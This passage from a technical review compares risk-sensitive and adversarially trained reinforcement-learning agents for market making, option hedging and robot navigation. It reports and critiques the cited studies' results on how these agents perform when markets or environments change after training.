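Training against the adversary reduced risk about as much as the larger penalty did, and the dealer kept slightly more profit and quoted a narrower spread. The advantage over the smaller penalty was slight, because the standard deviation fell by a further 0.7 but the mean also fell by 1.0. With the adversary, the developer has to choose a range for the trend instead of a penalty coefficient.

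Combining the two methods added little. Only the smaller running penalty improved the ratio of mean to standard deviation, from 9.78 to 9.85. Spooner and Savani suggest that a penalty may give the adversary more power and encourage the dealer to avoid trading altogether.

Whether the adversary helped also depended on what it controlled. When it could change only A or only k, it almost always chose the value that brought the fewest customers. Dealers trained against it had standard deviations of 13.1 and 12.7, no better than dealers trained in the fixed market without a penalty. Losing customers reduced their profit but did not lead them to hold less stock.

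To test unfamiliar conditions, Spooner and Savani moved dealers trained in the fixed market to the random one. Average wealth did not change, but its variance rose by an average of 98.1% (about 41% in standard deviation) across all reward settings, including those with inventory penalties. Variance rose by 86.0% for dealers that had trained in the random market, so varied training helped only a little. Part of the increase was unavoidable, because the number of customers now varied between episodes.

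Spooner and Savani state that training against an adversary that controlled the trend also gave the best results in random and adversarial markets, but they provide no figures for this. Even in those markets, conditions stayed within the ranges the adversary had used in training. The experiment did not test changes in volatility, which was the same in every market.

### Changes in rivals and order flow

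Fernández Vicente also tested agents as the number of rival dealers changed. Four agents trained against zero, one, five and seven learning rivals, respectively. Each then traded through a sequence of markets in which the number of rivals switched among these four values. The agents' objective gave 90% of the weight to profit and 10% to keeping inventory low.

| Agent | Average account value (start = 1) | Average absolute inventory |
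|---|---|---|
| Trained with no rivals | 1.14 | 323 |
| Trained with one rival | 1.14 | 502 |
| Trained with five rivals | 1.14 | 531 |
| Trained with seven rivals | 1.07 | 884 |
| Trained with no rivals, then kept learning quickly | 1.09 | 466 |
| Trained with no rivals, then kept learning slowly | 1.15 | 428 |
| Switching among the four trained agents | 1.21 | 448 |

The agent trained in the harshest market performed worst and held the most stock. This fits the results for the adversary that could only take customers away, since rivals do the same. Continued learning did not reliably help either. At the higher learning rate, new experience overwrote the agent's earlier learning, and it performed worse than the agent that had stopped learning.

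Switching between agents worked best. This method regularly gives each of the four agents a short trial, then assigns more trading time to those that have done well. Its result was close to the 1.22 achieved by always using the right agent for the current market. But every market in the sequence had been used to train one of the four agents, so the test does not show how switching would work in new conditions.

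Order flow can also become more one-sided. *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) trained dealers in a market where the probability that the next customer buys changes from one period to the next, ranging from 0.2 to 0.8. The typical period lasted 60 orders in training and between 15 and 240 in the tests.

Longer periods are dangerous because inventory builds up. If 80% of customers buy and the dealer fills every order without adjusting its quotes, it sells about 36 more units than it buys over 60 orders, and 144 more over 240. One of the study's two algorithms earned less as the periods grew longer and eventually lost money. The other remained profitable on average, but its tail risk increased. Its worst results became worse with longer periods, and worse still when buying or selling pressure tended to continue from one period into the next.

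*Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) varied how well informed the traders in a simulated market were. Informed orders hurt dealers most when the market as a whole was poorly informed. As more information entered the market, prices became more accurate, and the benefit to dealers eventually outweighed their losses to better-informed customers. A test with a few informed traders may therefore be harder for a dealer than one with many.

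*Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) compared an ordinary learned dealer with versions designed to be robust, using stock market data from 2019 and from 2020, when the COVID-19 crisis began. In one case, the ordinary dealer had a Sharpe ratio of 1.87, while a robust version tuned on validation profit reached 4.55 and one tuned on the validation Sharpe ratio reached 5.52. Robustness helped consistently in highly liquid stocks, and whether it was worthwhile depended more on liquidity than on volatility. A developer who adjusts a dealer's caution to volatility alone may therefore overlook the more important factor.

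### Dealers that stop quoting

Simulators with random customers can make trading look too easy. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) notes that dealers trained on replays of real orders often learn to stop quoting altogether. In real markets, the customers who accept a dealer's quote are disproportionately informed, so the dealer tends to lose on those trades.

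A dealer that never trades incurs no risk penalty under any of the three objectives, so a larger risk coefficient makes not trading more attractive. Cheridito and Weiss reduced the danger of an agent learning not to trade by starting training with a policy that was more likely to place each type of order than to do nothing.

Temporary withdrawal can still be sensible. *Robust Market Making* (2025) extends Spooner and Savani's adversarial training to dealers that may decline to quote, arguing that having to quote at all times increases losses in very volatile markets. The study of prediction markets also lets its dealer quote on one side only or not at all. A developer who allows this needs to check when the dealer quotes as well as how much risk it takes, because a dealer that withdraws only in a crisis and one that has stopped trading altogether can both have very small losses.

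## Simulation experiments: hedging agents in changed markets

A bank that has sold an option faces possible losses until the option expires, so it cannot avoid risk by doing nothing, as a dealer can when it stops quoting.

### How a network learns to hedge

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike. Suppose a bank sells a call with a strike of 100 on a share that costs 100 today and will cost either 110 or 90 tomorrow, with equal probability. The bank pays out 10 if the price rises and nothing if it falls. If the bank also buys half a share, it gains 5 on the share when the price rises and loses 5 when it falls, so it loses 5 overall either way. Buying the half share therefore removes the risk, and a premium of 5 covers the loss.

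If the share price can also, on rare occasions, jump to 130, a bank holding half a share loses 15 after a jump, before counting the premium. With three quarters of a share, it loses 7.5 after either a jump or a fall, and no other holding has a smaller worst-case loss. But if the jump never occurs in the training data, an agent holds half a share whether it penalises variance or maximises CVaR, because that removes all the risk in the data.

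Real prices can make many different moves between trades, and trading costs money, so a perfect hedge rarely exists. Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, proposed letting a neural network choose the hedge. On each trading date the network receives market information and outputs how much of each hedging instrument to hold. The final profit is

profit = p − Z + Σ δₖ·(Sₖ₊₁ − Sₖ) − trading costs,

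where p is the premium, Z is the payout on the option, Sₖ is the price on date k and δₖ is the holding. Training simulates a batch of price paths, calculates the profit on each and applies a risk measure to the whole batch. Since the formula for profit is explicit, a computer can work out how a small change in each network weight would alter the risk, and adjust all the weights together. The method needs no per-step reward, so it avoids the substitutes that variance and CVaR otherwise require.

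Buehler and colleagues allow any convex risk measure. This class is broader than the coherent measures because doubling a position may more than double its risk. Adding cash lowers the risk by exactly the amount added, so the premium doesn't affect which hedge is best, and researchers often leave it out.

The experiments below mostly use one of two measures. For CVaR, training adjusts the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula along with the network weights. Entropic risk applies the exponential utility of the dealer models, with λ as the risk aversion:

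entropic risk = (1/λ)·ln E[exp(−λ·profit)].

Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026) note in *Distributional Deep Hedging* that for small λ this objective is close to the mean-variance objective with a risk coefficient of λ/2. Like other agents trained on CVaR, a network that doesn't observe its running profit may miss the best CVaR hedge.

Banks often use several risk measures at once, and deep hedging normally requires a new network for each. Cherrat and colleagues instead train a model of the whole distribution of profit and apply the risk measure afterwards. This makes it easier to change the risk measure, but not to adapt to a different market, because the model still learns the distribution from the training paths.

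Most of the experiments use the Heston model, in which the variance of the share price is itself random. The variance tends to return to a long-run level, and a correlation setting can make it rise when the price falls, as often happens in stock markets. Volatility is the square root of variance, so a long-run variance of 0.04 corresponds to a volatility of 20% a year. Shares alone cannot hedge a change in variance, so the agents can also trade a variance swap, a contract whose value depends on how much the price fluctuates.

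### Small changes to price paths

Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image-recognition network misclassify a picture. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) applies the same kind of attack to hedges trained on CVaR in the Heston model.

The attack keeps the trained network fixed and calculates how a small change in each price would affect the loss on each path. It then moves the prices in the direction that increases the loss. It does this 20 times, scaling the changes back whenever they exceed a limit. The limit applies to an average over all the paths, so the attack can change some paths a lot and others hardly at all. Only the largest price change on each path counts towards that average, so moving every price by 0.1 uses no more of the limit than moving one price by 0.1.

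An attack can therefore make the price zigzag, which costs money for a bank that is hedging an option it has sold. Suppose the bank holds 0.5 shares when the price is 100 and 0.6 shares when it is 104. If the price rises from 100 to 104 and falls back, the bank buys 0.1 shares at 104, sells them at 100 and loses 0.4.

The table shows the CVaR loss, which is CVaR with its sign reversed, so lower figures are better.

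| Size of attack | Prices only | Prices and variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 1.96 | 1.97 |
| 0.05 | 2.14 | 2.15 |
| 0.1 | 2.45 | 2.47 |
| 0.3 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| 0.5 | 8.07 | 7.74 |

The loss grows much faster than the attack. If the loss had kept rising at its initial rate of about 3.6 per unit of attack, it would have reached only 3.7 at an attack size of 0.5. The first-order formula of Schneider and colleagues would therefore greatly understate the damage from a large attack.

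Even 8.07 may not be the worst case. An attack on both prices and variance can leave the variance alone, so its worst case should be at least as harmful as that of an attack on prices only. The table shows less harm at size 0.5, so the search must have missed a worse attack.

He and colleagues also checked how visible the changes were. An attack of size 0.01 altered the covariance matrix of the prices, whose overall size was about 386, by about 0.14. Attacks smaller than 0.1 changed the autocorrelations by less than 0.005. A developer who compared only these statistics could easily conclude that the simulated prices still matched the market. However, the attack uses the network's weights and the whole price path, including future prices. Ordinary price changes aren't chosen this way, so the figures describe a stress test and not a likely loss.

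To make the hedge more robust, He and colleagues included the attack in training. They first trained the network normally for 300 passes through the data. For another 400 passes, they alternated between attacking the current network and training it on the altered paths. In some versions, the original paths also counted towards the training loss. Training on 100,000 paths took about ten hours, roughly ten times as long as standard training.

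A hedge trained against attacks of size 0.1 had a CVaR loss of 1.98 without an attack, about 0.05 more than the standard hedge in the table. Under an attack of size 0.5, its loss was 4.32, a little over half of the standard hedge's.

### When training paths are scarce

Adversarial training helped most in a test where the market did not change. He et al. trained hedges on 5,000 to 100,000 paths from a Heston model and tested them on a million new paths from the same model. Adversarial training in this test altered both prices and variance.

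| Training paths | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.21 | 2.86 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 2.55 |
| 20,000 | 2.20 | 2.11 |
| 50,000 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| 100,000 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

Trained on 5,000 paths, the standard hedge lost more than three times as much as it did when trained on 100,000, although both networks trained on the right market. The worst standard hedge lost 10.62, compared with 3.60 for the worst adversarial one. A network can closely fit chance patterns in a small sample, and CVaR makes this worse because the network learns from only a fraction of the paths. Altering the paths during training makes those patterns harder to exploit.

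The best attack size supports this explanation. He and colleagues chose the attack size by testing on separate paths, and it fell from 0.5 with 5,000 training paths to 0.005 with 100,000. A developer who used this method with plenty of simulated paths would have chosen almost no adversarial training, because the method didn't account for a future change in the market.

They then created 100 versions of the Heston model, multiplying each parameter by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, and simulated 10,000 paths from each. The results were close to those in the unchanged market. He and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness, but the test was mild. A 10% rise in long-run variance raises volatility by only about 5%, for example from 20% to 21%. As before, most of adversarial training's advantage on these paths came from the small training sample.

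The advantage almost disappeared in the Black–Scholes model, where volatility is constant. With 5,000 paths, the standard hedge had a loss of 2.414 and the adversarial one 2.411. He and colleagues attribute the small gap to the model's simplicity. But they also switched from CVaR to entropic risk and from two hedging instruments to one, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the risk measure.

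### A market that becomes more volatile

Schneider and colleagues tested a much larger change, simulating eight consecutive blocks of 4,000 paths in the Heston model. From the first block to the last, the long-run variance rose in equal steps from 0.04 to 0.16, which doubled volatility from 20% to 40%. The average growth rate of the share price also rose, from zero to 20% a year.

The hedges were trained on the first five blocks, in which volatility reaches 33%. Block 6 was used to choose the settings, and blocks 7 and 8 were used for testing. The training objective for all the hedges was CVaR with a tail share of 0.05.

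The adversary has the two budgets described earlier, one for reweighting paths and one for moving them. The weight of a path grows exponentially with the current hedge's loss on it. In one illustration, the weights became so uneven that 4,000 paths carried about as much information as 691 equally weighted ones. CVaR already concentrates on the worst 5% of paths, so the reweighting shifts training further towards the worst of those. The adversary moves paths by altering prices and variances, as in the attack by He and colleagues. Half of the training loss comes from the altered data and half from the original paths.

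| Training method | CVaR loss, block 6 | CVaR loss, block 7 | CVaR loss, block 8 | Mean profit, block 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.87 | 7.95 | 8.99 | −4.53 |
| Reweighting only | 6.32 | 7.24 | 8.13 | −4.56 |
| Moving paths only | 6.25 | 7.05 | 7.81 | −4.59 |
| Both | 6.01 | 6.64 | 7.27 | −4.57 |
| Standard, recent blocks count more | 6.65 | 7.74 | 8.71 | −4.53 |
| Both, recent blocks count more | 5.95 | 6.60 | 7.22 | −4.58 |

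Using both changes cut the CVaR loss in block 8 by 1.72, or 19%, and lowered mean profit by only 0.04. The percentage depends on whether the figures include the premium. They may leave it out, which would explain why the mean profits are negative. Adding a premium of 4.5 for the bank would reduce the two CVaR losses to 4.49 and 2.77, and the same improvement would then be a 38% cut.

Giving recent blocks more weight helped less. In the theory behind the method, the weight of a block falls with the square of its age until it reaches zero. For example, the newest of the five training blocks might get 28% of the weight and the oldest 9%, instead of 20% each. This would raise the average long-run variance in training from 0.074 to about 0.083, still far below the 0.16 in block 8. Training only on the newest block would raise the variance only to 0.109.

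The design of the test also favoured the adversarial method. Schneider and colleagues found that the adversary mainly made prices fluctuate more along the way and changed the final price relatively little. The agent was therefore trained for a more volatile market, and the test market did become more volatile. The researchers also chose how much the adversary could alter the price paths by testing on block 6, where volatility was already higher than in training. A developer who had the block 6 paths could have added them to the training data instead.

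When the market stayed the same, tuning on separate test paths selected small path changes and no reweighting, which removed most of the method's protection against market changes. The CVaR loss fell by only 2.4%, from 3.63 to 3.54. This is reassuring if the tuning data resemble the market in which the agent will trade. If they come from a calm period just before a crisis, the same tuning would remove the protection when the agent needs it.

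Trading costs reduced the benefit. With a cost of 0.5% of the value traded, the combined method cut the CVaR loss in block 8 by 6.6%, and average spending on trading rose from 1.00 to 1.13. Moving paths alone now made the CVaR loss worse. Schneider and colleagues suggest that trading costs already make the standard hedge trade more smoothly, leaving less for the adversary to improve.

They also tried an objective that gives equal weight to CVaR and mean profit. The combined method improved this objective by 3% in block 8, while mean profit fell from −5.55 to −5.68. A bank that cares about average profit as well as the tail would therefore gain much less than the headline figure of 19%.

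### Drawing the parameters from a range

A simpler approach is to vary the market model during training. Lütkebohmert, Schmidt and Sester (2021), in *Robust deep hedging*, describe the share price by the equation

dX = (b₀ + b₁X) dt + (a₀ + a₁X)^γ dW,

where the first term is the expected change in the price and the second is its random change. They estimate the five parameters over many past periods and use the highest and lowest estimates as the ends of a range. At every step of every simulated path, they draw a new value for each parameter, with all values in its range equally likely.

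The network minimises the average squared hedging error. Drawing the parameters increased the training time from 318 to 396 seconds in one test. Lütkebohmert and colleagues report much smaller hedging errors than those of classical strategies on data from the COVID-19 period, when prices were unusually volatile.

The "robust" network is trained on the average over random parameter draws, rather than on the worst parameters. Drawing new values at every step also makes extreme periods rare. Suppose the daily volatility is equally likely to take any value between 10% and 30% a year. Over 30 days the high and low values largely cancel, so almost every month has an overall volatility near 21%. A month at a steady 30% would be about eleven standard deviations from the average. Drawing the parameters once per path would give the network many more months that are volatile throughout.

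*Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) adds a different safeguard, hard limits on trading, to a CVaR-trained agent. A filter makes the smallest change to each proposed trade that keeps the position and the speed of trading within set limits. The stress tests, all in simulated markets, alter option-implied volatility, the correlation between shares and volatility, and the effect of trades on prices. The limits apply whatever the market does, but they don't cap the agent's losses. A strict limit on trading speed could even prevent the agent from adjusting its hedge during a crash.

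### Tests based on stock prices

He and colleagues compared their method with robust deep hedging using the prices of Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Berkshire Hathaway. They fitted the price equation above to data from before 9 March 2020 and trained the hedges on simulated paths. One set of paths used a single estimate of the parameters, from the most recent 250 days. The other drew parameters from the range of estimates since September 2008. The hedges were for an Asian put, which pays out if the average price over its life is below the starting price. They trained all the hedges to minimise entropic risk, including those from robust deep hedging, which originally used squared error.

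The main comparison follows one real price path for each company, starting on 9 March 2020. Another test uses 300 windows of 30 days from March 2020 to September 2021. The table shows results averaged over the five companies, with starting prices scaled to 10.

| Training paths | Training method | Profit on the single path | Entropic loss over 300 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | Standard | −2.19 | 0.275 |
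| Range of estimates | Standard | −0.43 | 0.299 |
| Single estimate | Adversarial | −0.40 | 0.218 |
| Range of estimates | Adversarial | −0.37 | 0.308 |

Drawing parameters from a range seems to remove most of the loss on the single paths, but it makes the average result over the 300 windows slightly worse. One path per company is too little evidence to rank hedges, because luck on a single path can make a good hedge lose or a bad one profit. He and colleagues suggest that the range also included old estimates that no longer described the market.

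Adversarial training on the single estimate did best for all five companies. This is the strongest evidence from real prices in these studies, but the test windows overlap heavily. The period contains only about 13 non-overlapping 30-day windows, most of them after the crash of March 2020. The five companies also went through the same market events, so their results are not independent.

Schneider and colleagues used the same five stocks but tested their hedges only on simulated paths. They fitted one model to prices from 2008 to 2019 for training, another to 2020–2023 for choosing the settings, and a third to 2024–2025 for the test. The test measures how the hedges respond to a change in the fitted parameters, but it cannot include price behaviour that the equation cannot produce, such as a sudden jump.

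The combined method had a lower entropic risk than the standard hedge in six of ten comparisons, by about 1% to 11%, but mean profit fell in all six. In three others, tuning on the 2020–2023 model favoured standard training, so the two hedges were the same. In the remaining case the combined method was slightly worse. The test period was calmer than the tuning period for every stock (Microsoft's volatility, for example, fell from 33% to 22%), so these results give little evidence of how the method would perform in a move into a crisis.

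The risk measure limits what this test can show. Schneider and colleagues set λ to 13, at which rare losses dominate the result. Suppose a hedge breaks even except for a loss of 1 with probability 0.001. Its CVaR loss at tail share 0.05 is 0.02, but its entropic risk is 0.47. A rare loss of 2 would raise the entropic risk to 1.47. Because of this sensitivity, they capped losses at 1, a tenth of the starting share price. The two hedges would then have the same score, so an agent trained this way has no reason to prefer a loss of 1 to a much larger one, and the test would not reveal the difference.

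### Harder markets and unsuitable training data

A hedging agent may do worse after a market change because the new market is harder for any agent to hedge, or because the agent learned a hedge that suits only the old market. To tell these explanations apart, a study needs to compare the agent with one trained on the new market.

Schneider and colleagues did not train a hedge on the later blocks, so the effect of the harder market can only be estimated roughly. Volatility rises by about 13% between blocks 6 and 8. If losses grew in proportion to volatility, the harder market alone would raise the standard hedge's CVaR loss from 6.87 to about 7.75, but it rose to 8.99. The combined method achieved 7.27 in the same block with the same original paths and risk measure, so at least 1.72 of the standard hedge's loss was avoidable.

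He et al. provide a cleaner comparison, although they did not present it for this purpose. They trained hedges on two sets of simulated stock paths and tested both on the set with a range of parameters. The table gives the entropic loss after training on 100,000 paths, averaged over the five companies.

| Training paths | Training method | Tested on single estimate | Tested on range of estimates |
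|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | Standard | 0.167 | 0.638 |
| Single estimate | Adversarial | 0.163 | 0.545 |
| Range of estimates | Standard | Not tested | 0.316 |
| Range of estimates | Adversarial | Not tested | 0.262 |

When the market changed, the standard hedge's loss rose by 0.47. Harder conditions account for 0.15 of this, because a standard hedge trained on the new paths still lost that much more than the original hedge did on its own market. The other 0.32, about two thirds of the increase, came from training on the wrong paths. Adversarial training on the wrong paths recovered less than a third of this 0.32. Training on the new paths therefore helped much more, but a developer can do that only after somebody has predicted or observed the change.

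The two-thirds figure is probably too low. Training on the range of parameters gave erratic results, and for Alphabet the standard hedge's loss rose from 0.128 to 0.221 when the number of paths increased from 50,000 to 100,000. With a better hedge for the new market, less of the increase would be attributed to harder conditions and more to the training data.

These experiments don't show whether CVaR, entropic risk or a variance penalty copes best with change. That would require training a hedge with each objective on the same old paths and testing them all on the same new ones. Schneider and colleagues come closest, but they compared objectives in an unchanged market with trading costs. A standard hedge trained only on CVaR had a CVaR loss of 4.49 and a mean profit of −3.00, while one trained on an equal mix of CVaR and mean profit had a CVaR loss of 4.50 and a mean profit of −2.93. The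 choice of objective made almost no difference to the CVaR loss there, whereas the change in training paths doubled the loss in the test by He and colleagues.

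## Experiments outside finance: navigation, robots and language models

Researchers can change the terrain or the physics in a robot simulator at will, so robotics offers more direct comparisons than finance does of how CVaR-trained and risk-neutral agents perform in a changed environment.

### Obstacles that moved after training

In 2015, Chow and colleagues simulated a vehicle crossing a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles. Each move costs 1. Hitting an obstacle costs 40 and ends the trip. With probability 0.05, the vehicle slips to a random neighbouring square. On the same map, they trained one policy to minimise the average cost and another to minimise CVaR at tail share 0.11. They then made 20 altered maps by moving each obstacle one square with probability 0.5, and ran each policy 20 times on each map without retraining.

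The risk-neutral policy failed in over 120 of the 400 runs and the CVaR policy in 5. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average cost was about 4% higher (18.88 against 18.14). This understates how much longer its routes were, because each move is discounted by 5% relative to the one before, which caps the cost of any route at 20. Without the discount, the averages correspond to roughly 56 and 46 moves, so the CVaR policy's routes were about a fifth longer.

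The discount also reduced the risk-neutral policy's incentive to avoid collisions. A collision on the 40th move adds only about 5 to the total cost instead of 40, so a larger penalty might have made this policy safer too. Runs on the same map share obstacles, which makes the sample closer to 20 independent trials than to 400, but the gap is still too large to be due to chance.

The vehicle learned to keep its distance from obstacles because it sometimes slips. On each move from a square beside an obstacle, it has a 1.25% chance of slipping into the obstacle. Such collisions belong to the worst 11% of trips, which CVaR can weight up to nine times as heavily as the average does, so a route farther from obstacles becomes worthwhile. The same distance helps when an obstacle shifts by one square, because an obstacle two squares from the route cannot then block it. If all four directions are equally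 likely, an obstacle moves onto any particular neighbouring square one time in eight. A route that passes right beside three obstacles then has a one-in-three chance of being blocked, which is close to the failure rate of the risk-neutral policy.

The theorem that links CVaR to reweighting does not cover this change, because an obstacle that moves into a previously empty square causes collisions that had zero probability in training. The CVaR policy did well because the same precaution happened to work against both dangers. Hau and colleagues later showed that the policy's value iteration can choose the wrong action, but the failure counts come from running the finished policy. A dealer who holds a small inventory has similar protection against price falls.

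### A walking robot in eight unfamiliar conditions

Hesitation hurts performance in some tasks, so keeping a distance is not always the right precaution. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a four-legged robot to walk at a commanded speed. Their algorithm maximises the average return subject to a minimum CVaR, which rises with a moving average of the robot's VaR as the robot improves. Because CVaR cannot exceed VaR, the robot usually falls short of the minimum, so training keeps focusing on its worst episodes while still learning from the good ones.

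They trained policies at five tail shares from 0.05 to 0.75, plus a standard PPO agent without the constraint. All of them trained in simulation on flat ground, with noisy sensors and slight variations in the joints. They then tested ten trained copies of each policy in eight new conditions.

| Change | Best policy |
|---|---|
| The velocity sensor drifts | Strongly risk-averse |
| Joint commands arrive 0.05 seconds late | Strongly risk-averse |
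| The ground is rough, with height differences of up to 10 cm | Strongly risk-averse |
| A random push every 5 seconds | Strongly risk-averse |
| Friction varies | Tail share 0.25 |
| Old sensor readings often replace current ones | Tail share 0.25 |
| Joint stiffness varies far more than in training | Standard PPO |
| The ground slopes by 20 degrees | Standard PPO |

In the drifting-sensor and delay environments, the policy with tail share 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's mean and CVaR. The study's summary reports this result for unseen environments in general, but it applies to only these two of the eight.

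Zeng and Dixit say PPO won in two conditions because those were the closest to training. That is hard to accept for the 20-degree slope, since the robot had trained only on flat ground. Another possibility is that short, careful steps work less well on a slope. Tests on a real Unitree Go2 robot give this some support.

| Setting | Success, 0.05 | Success, 0.25 | Success, PPO | Reward per second, 0.05 | Reward per second, 0.25 | Reward per second, PPO |
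|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| Ramp | 55% | 70% | 30% | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| Turf with hidden soft cones | 85% | 60% | 55% | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

The most cautious policy failed to climb the ramp about 30% of the time. But PPO, the best policy on the simulated slope, did worst on the real ramp, where it lost its balance after unexpected contacts, so choosing a policy by its simulated performance would have been a mistake. The samples are also small. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per policy and setting, although a success rate of 30% is impossible with 15 trials and would be possible with 20.

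### Choosing a policy by trial

Since no tail share was best everywhere, Zeng and Dixit let the robot choose during deployment. They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The robot tries each policy briefly, then repeatedly picks the one with the highest value of

average reward + √(2vL/N) + 3BL/N.

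Here v is the variance of the policy's rewards so far, N is the number of times the robot has tried the policy, B is the range of possible rewards, and L grows slowly with the total number of trials. The last two terms are a bonus for uncertainty. A policy with few trials gets a large bonus, so one unlucky start does not rule it out.

The robot took about two minutes to settle on the policy with the highest reward, which was PPO on flat ground and tail share 0.25 on the ramp. On the turf, it ruled out tail share 0.05, even though that policy stayed upright most often, and divided its choices between the other two.

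The bandit maximises the average of the training reward, which mainly measures how well the robot follows speed commands. It therefore chooses among risk-averse policies by a risk-neutral rule. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge this, and also that the method assumes stable average rewards. In a trading version, two calm minutes or months before a crash would also lead the bandit to favour the least cautious policy. Fernández Vicente's method of switching among trained dealers has the same weakness.

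### Crowds and a learned margin

CVaR can also enter as a constraint on each movement. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, simulated a robot crossing a crowd of moving obstacles that mostly go forward but sometimes veer left or right. A safety filter makes the smallest change to the robot's proposed movement that satisfies

μ − kσ ≥ 0

for each of the three nearest obstacles and each way it might move. The quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ combines the present gap with the speed at which the gap is closing. The robot may therefore approach quickly from far away but must slow down nearby. The factor k comes from the CVaR of a normal distribution and rises as the tail share gets smaller.

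With a fixed tail share, the filter may make the robot too cautious in open space. When obstacles close in from several sides, there may be no movement that satisfies every constraint. DiffCVaR uses a neural network to set the tail share and an extra safety distance for each obstacle, and learns both together with the robot's movements.

All learning took place with 20 obstacles. The table shows the share of trips that reached the goal, over 500 trips per condition.

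| Method | 20 obstacles | 30 obstacles | Larger obstacles | Average time with 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with a fixed tail share | 54.6% | 40.4% | 47.2% | 6.8 s |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 58.2% | 42.4% | 49.6% | 5.9 s |
| Plain reinforcement learning, filter added afterwards | 65.0% | 48.2% | 58.2% | 6.3 s |
| DiffCVaR | 97.0% | 88.2% | 95.2% | 16.3 s |

The fixed filter did slightly worse than plain reinforcement learning in every column, so a CVaR constraint alone gave no protection against a denser crowd. DiffCVaR lost only 9 percentage points with 30 obstacles, but its successful trips took nearly three times as long as those of plain reinforcement learning. That gap may arise partly because the averages leave out failed trips, and DiffCVaR completed many difficult trips that the others did not. It is also unclear how much the extra obstacles slowed DiffCVaR,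 because Wang and colleagues give its average time with 20 obstacles as 6.9 seconds in one comparison and 14.4 in another.

Tests of DiffCVaR's separate parts suggest that learning the distance mattered more than learning the tail share. In the training crowd, a filter with both fixed succeeded in 84.8% of trips. Learning only the tail share raised this to 85.4%, learning only the distance raised it to 92.0%, and learning both raised it to 97.0%. Plain reinforcement learning with DiffCVaR's richer representation of the crowd reached 80.4%, so much of DiffCVaR's lead over the 58.2% in the table does not come from CVaR.

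Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability of a safe trip, but it is of little use at their settings. They allow a total risk of 0.5 at each step of a tenth of a second. Over a six-second trip, the simple bound is 0.5⁶⁰, which is practically zero, and their tighter version gives about one in a million. The high success rates are therefore an experimental result, and they depend on the simulator supplying the true probabilities of going forward or veering, which never changed. The tests varied the number and size of the obstacles, but the filter never had to calculate CVaR from a wrong distribution.

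### Adding caution after training

Adjusting risk takes less computation if one agent learns the whole distribution of returns and applies CVaR only when it acts. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* with a simulated boat that has to avoid obstacles and cannot observe the currents. The boat was trained to maximize average return. The table shows its success rate under six rules for choosing actions, on new layouts from the generator used in training.

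| Rule during deployment | Easy setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at tail share 0.25 | 30.7% | 17.3% |
| CVaR at tail share 0.5 | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| CVaR at tail share 0.75 | 92.0% | 67.3% |
| Average return | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Smaller tail share near obstacles | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Tail share based on the spread of predicted bad outcomes | 89.3% | 65.3% |

More caution led to more crashes and departures from the permitted area, which the study counts together. Zhang and colleagues blame the loss of information when the rule ignores three quarters of the predicted outcomes. The predictions also assume that the boat will maximise average return after the current move, but it will apply CVaR again at the next one. Adapting the tail share to the surroundings did not solve the problem, and was at best 0.7 points better than using the average.

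Their own method varies the weights on good and bad outcomes during early training. During deployment, it evaluates each action under the worst weights within a small KL divergence of equal weights. The agent succeeded in 97.3% of easy trips and 86.7% of hard ones. With the same training, evaluating actions by their average return instead gave success rates of 96.0% and 82.7%, so most of the gain came from training.

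The deployment rule that worked best for the boat was close to risk-neutral. With a KL limit of 0.005, it lowers an action's score by about √(2 × 0.005), or 0.1, standard deviations. CVaR at a tail share of 0.25 would lower the score by 1.27 standard deviations if returns were normally distributed.

The results were different for a simulated indoor drone. The standard version was trained with a different tail share in each episode, and its best fixed setting during deployment was 0.5, which gave a success rate of 70.2%. Caution seems to work better when the agent has been trained with it.

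### Generating hard training cases

A developer can also use CVaR to generate the trajectories an agent trains on. The method in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* trains a diffusion model on the agent's experience. The model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a complete, plausible trajectory remains. At each step, the method also pushes the trajectory towards a lower predicted return. The agent trains on these unfavourable trajectories and collects new experience, and the cycle repeats.

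The tail share α sets the strength of the reweighting. The method spreads CVaR's reweighting limit of 1/α equally over the N noise-removal steps, so each step gets a factor of (1/α)^(1/N). With a tail share of 0.1 and 100 steps, that is about 1.023 per step.

The study trained agents on five simulated control tasks with fixed physics, then changed properties such as mass, friction, gravity and motor strength. The new method matched or beat the other methods in most of the tests, but it often scored higher before the changes too. On the two-legged Walker robot, it scored 4,358 in the training environment, against 3,489 for PolyGRAD, the same kind of diffusion method without the adversarial component. Its higher scores after a change may therefore partly reflect better training in general.

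The comparison is cleaner on Hopper, the one-legged robot. PolyGRAD scored slightly higher under the training physics, with 3,347 against 3,280, but the adversarial method held up better when the physics changed. Here the CVaR-based training does appear to have improved robustness, with little loss of performance under the original physics.

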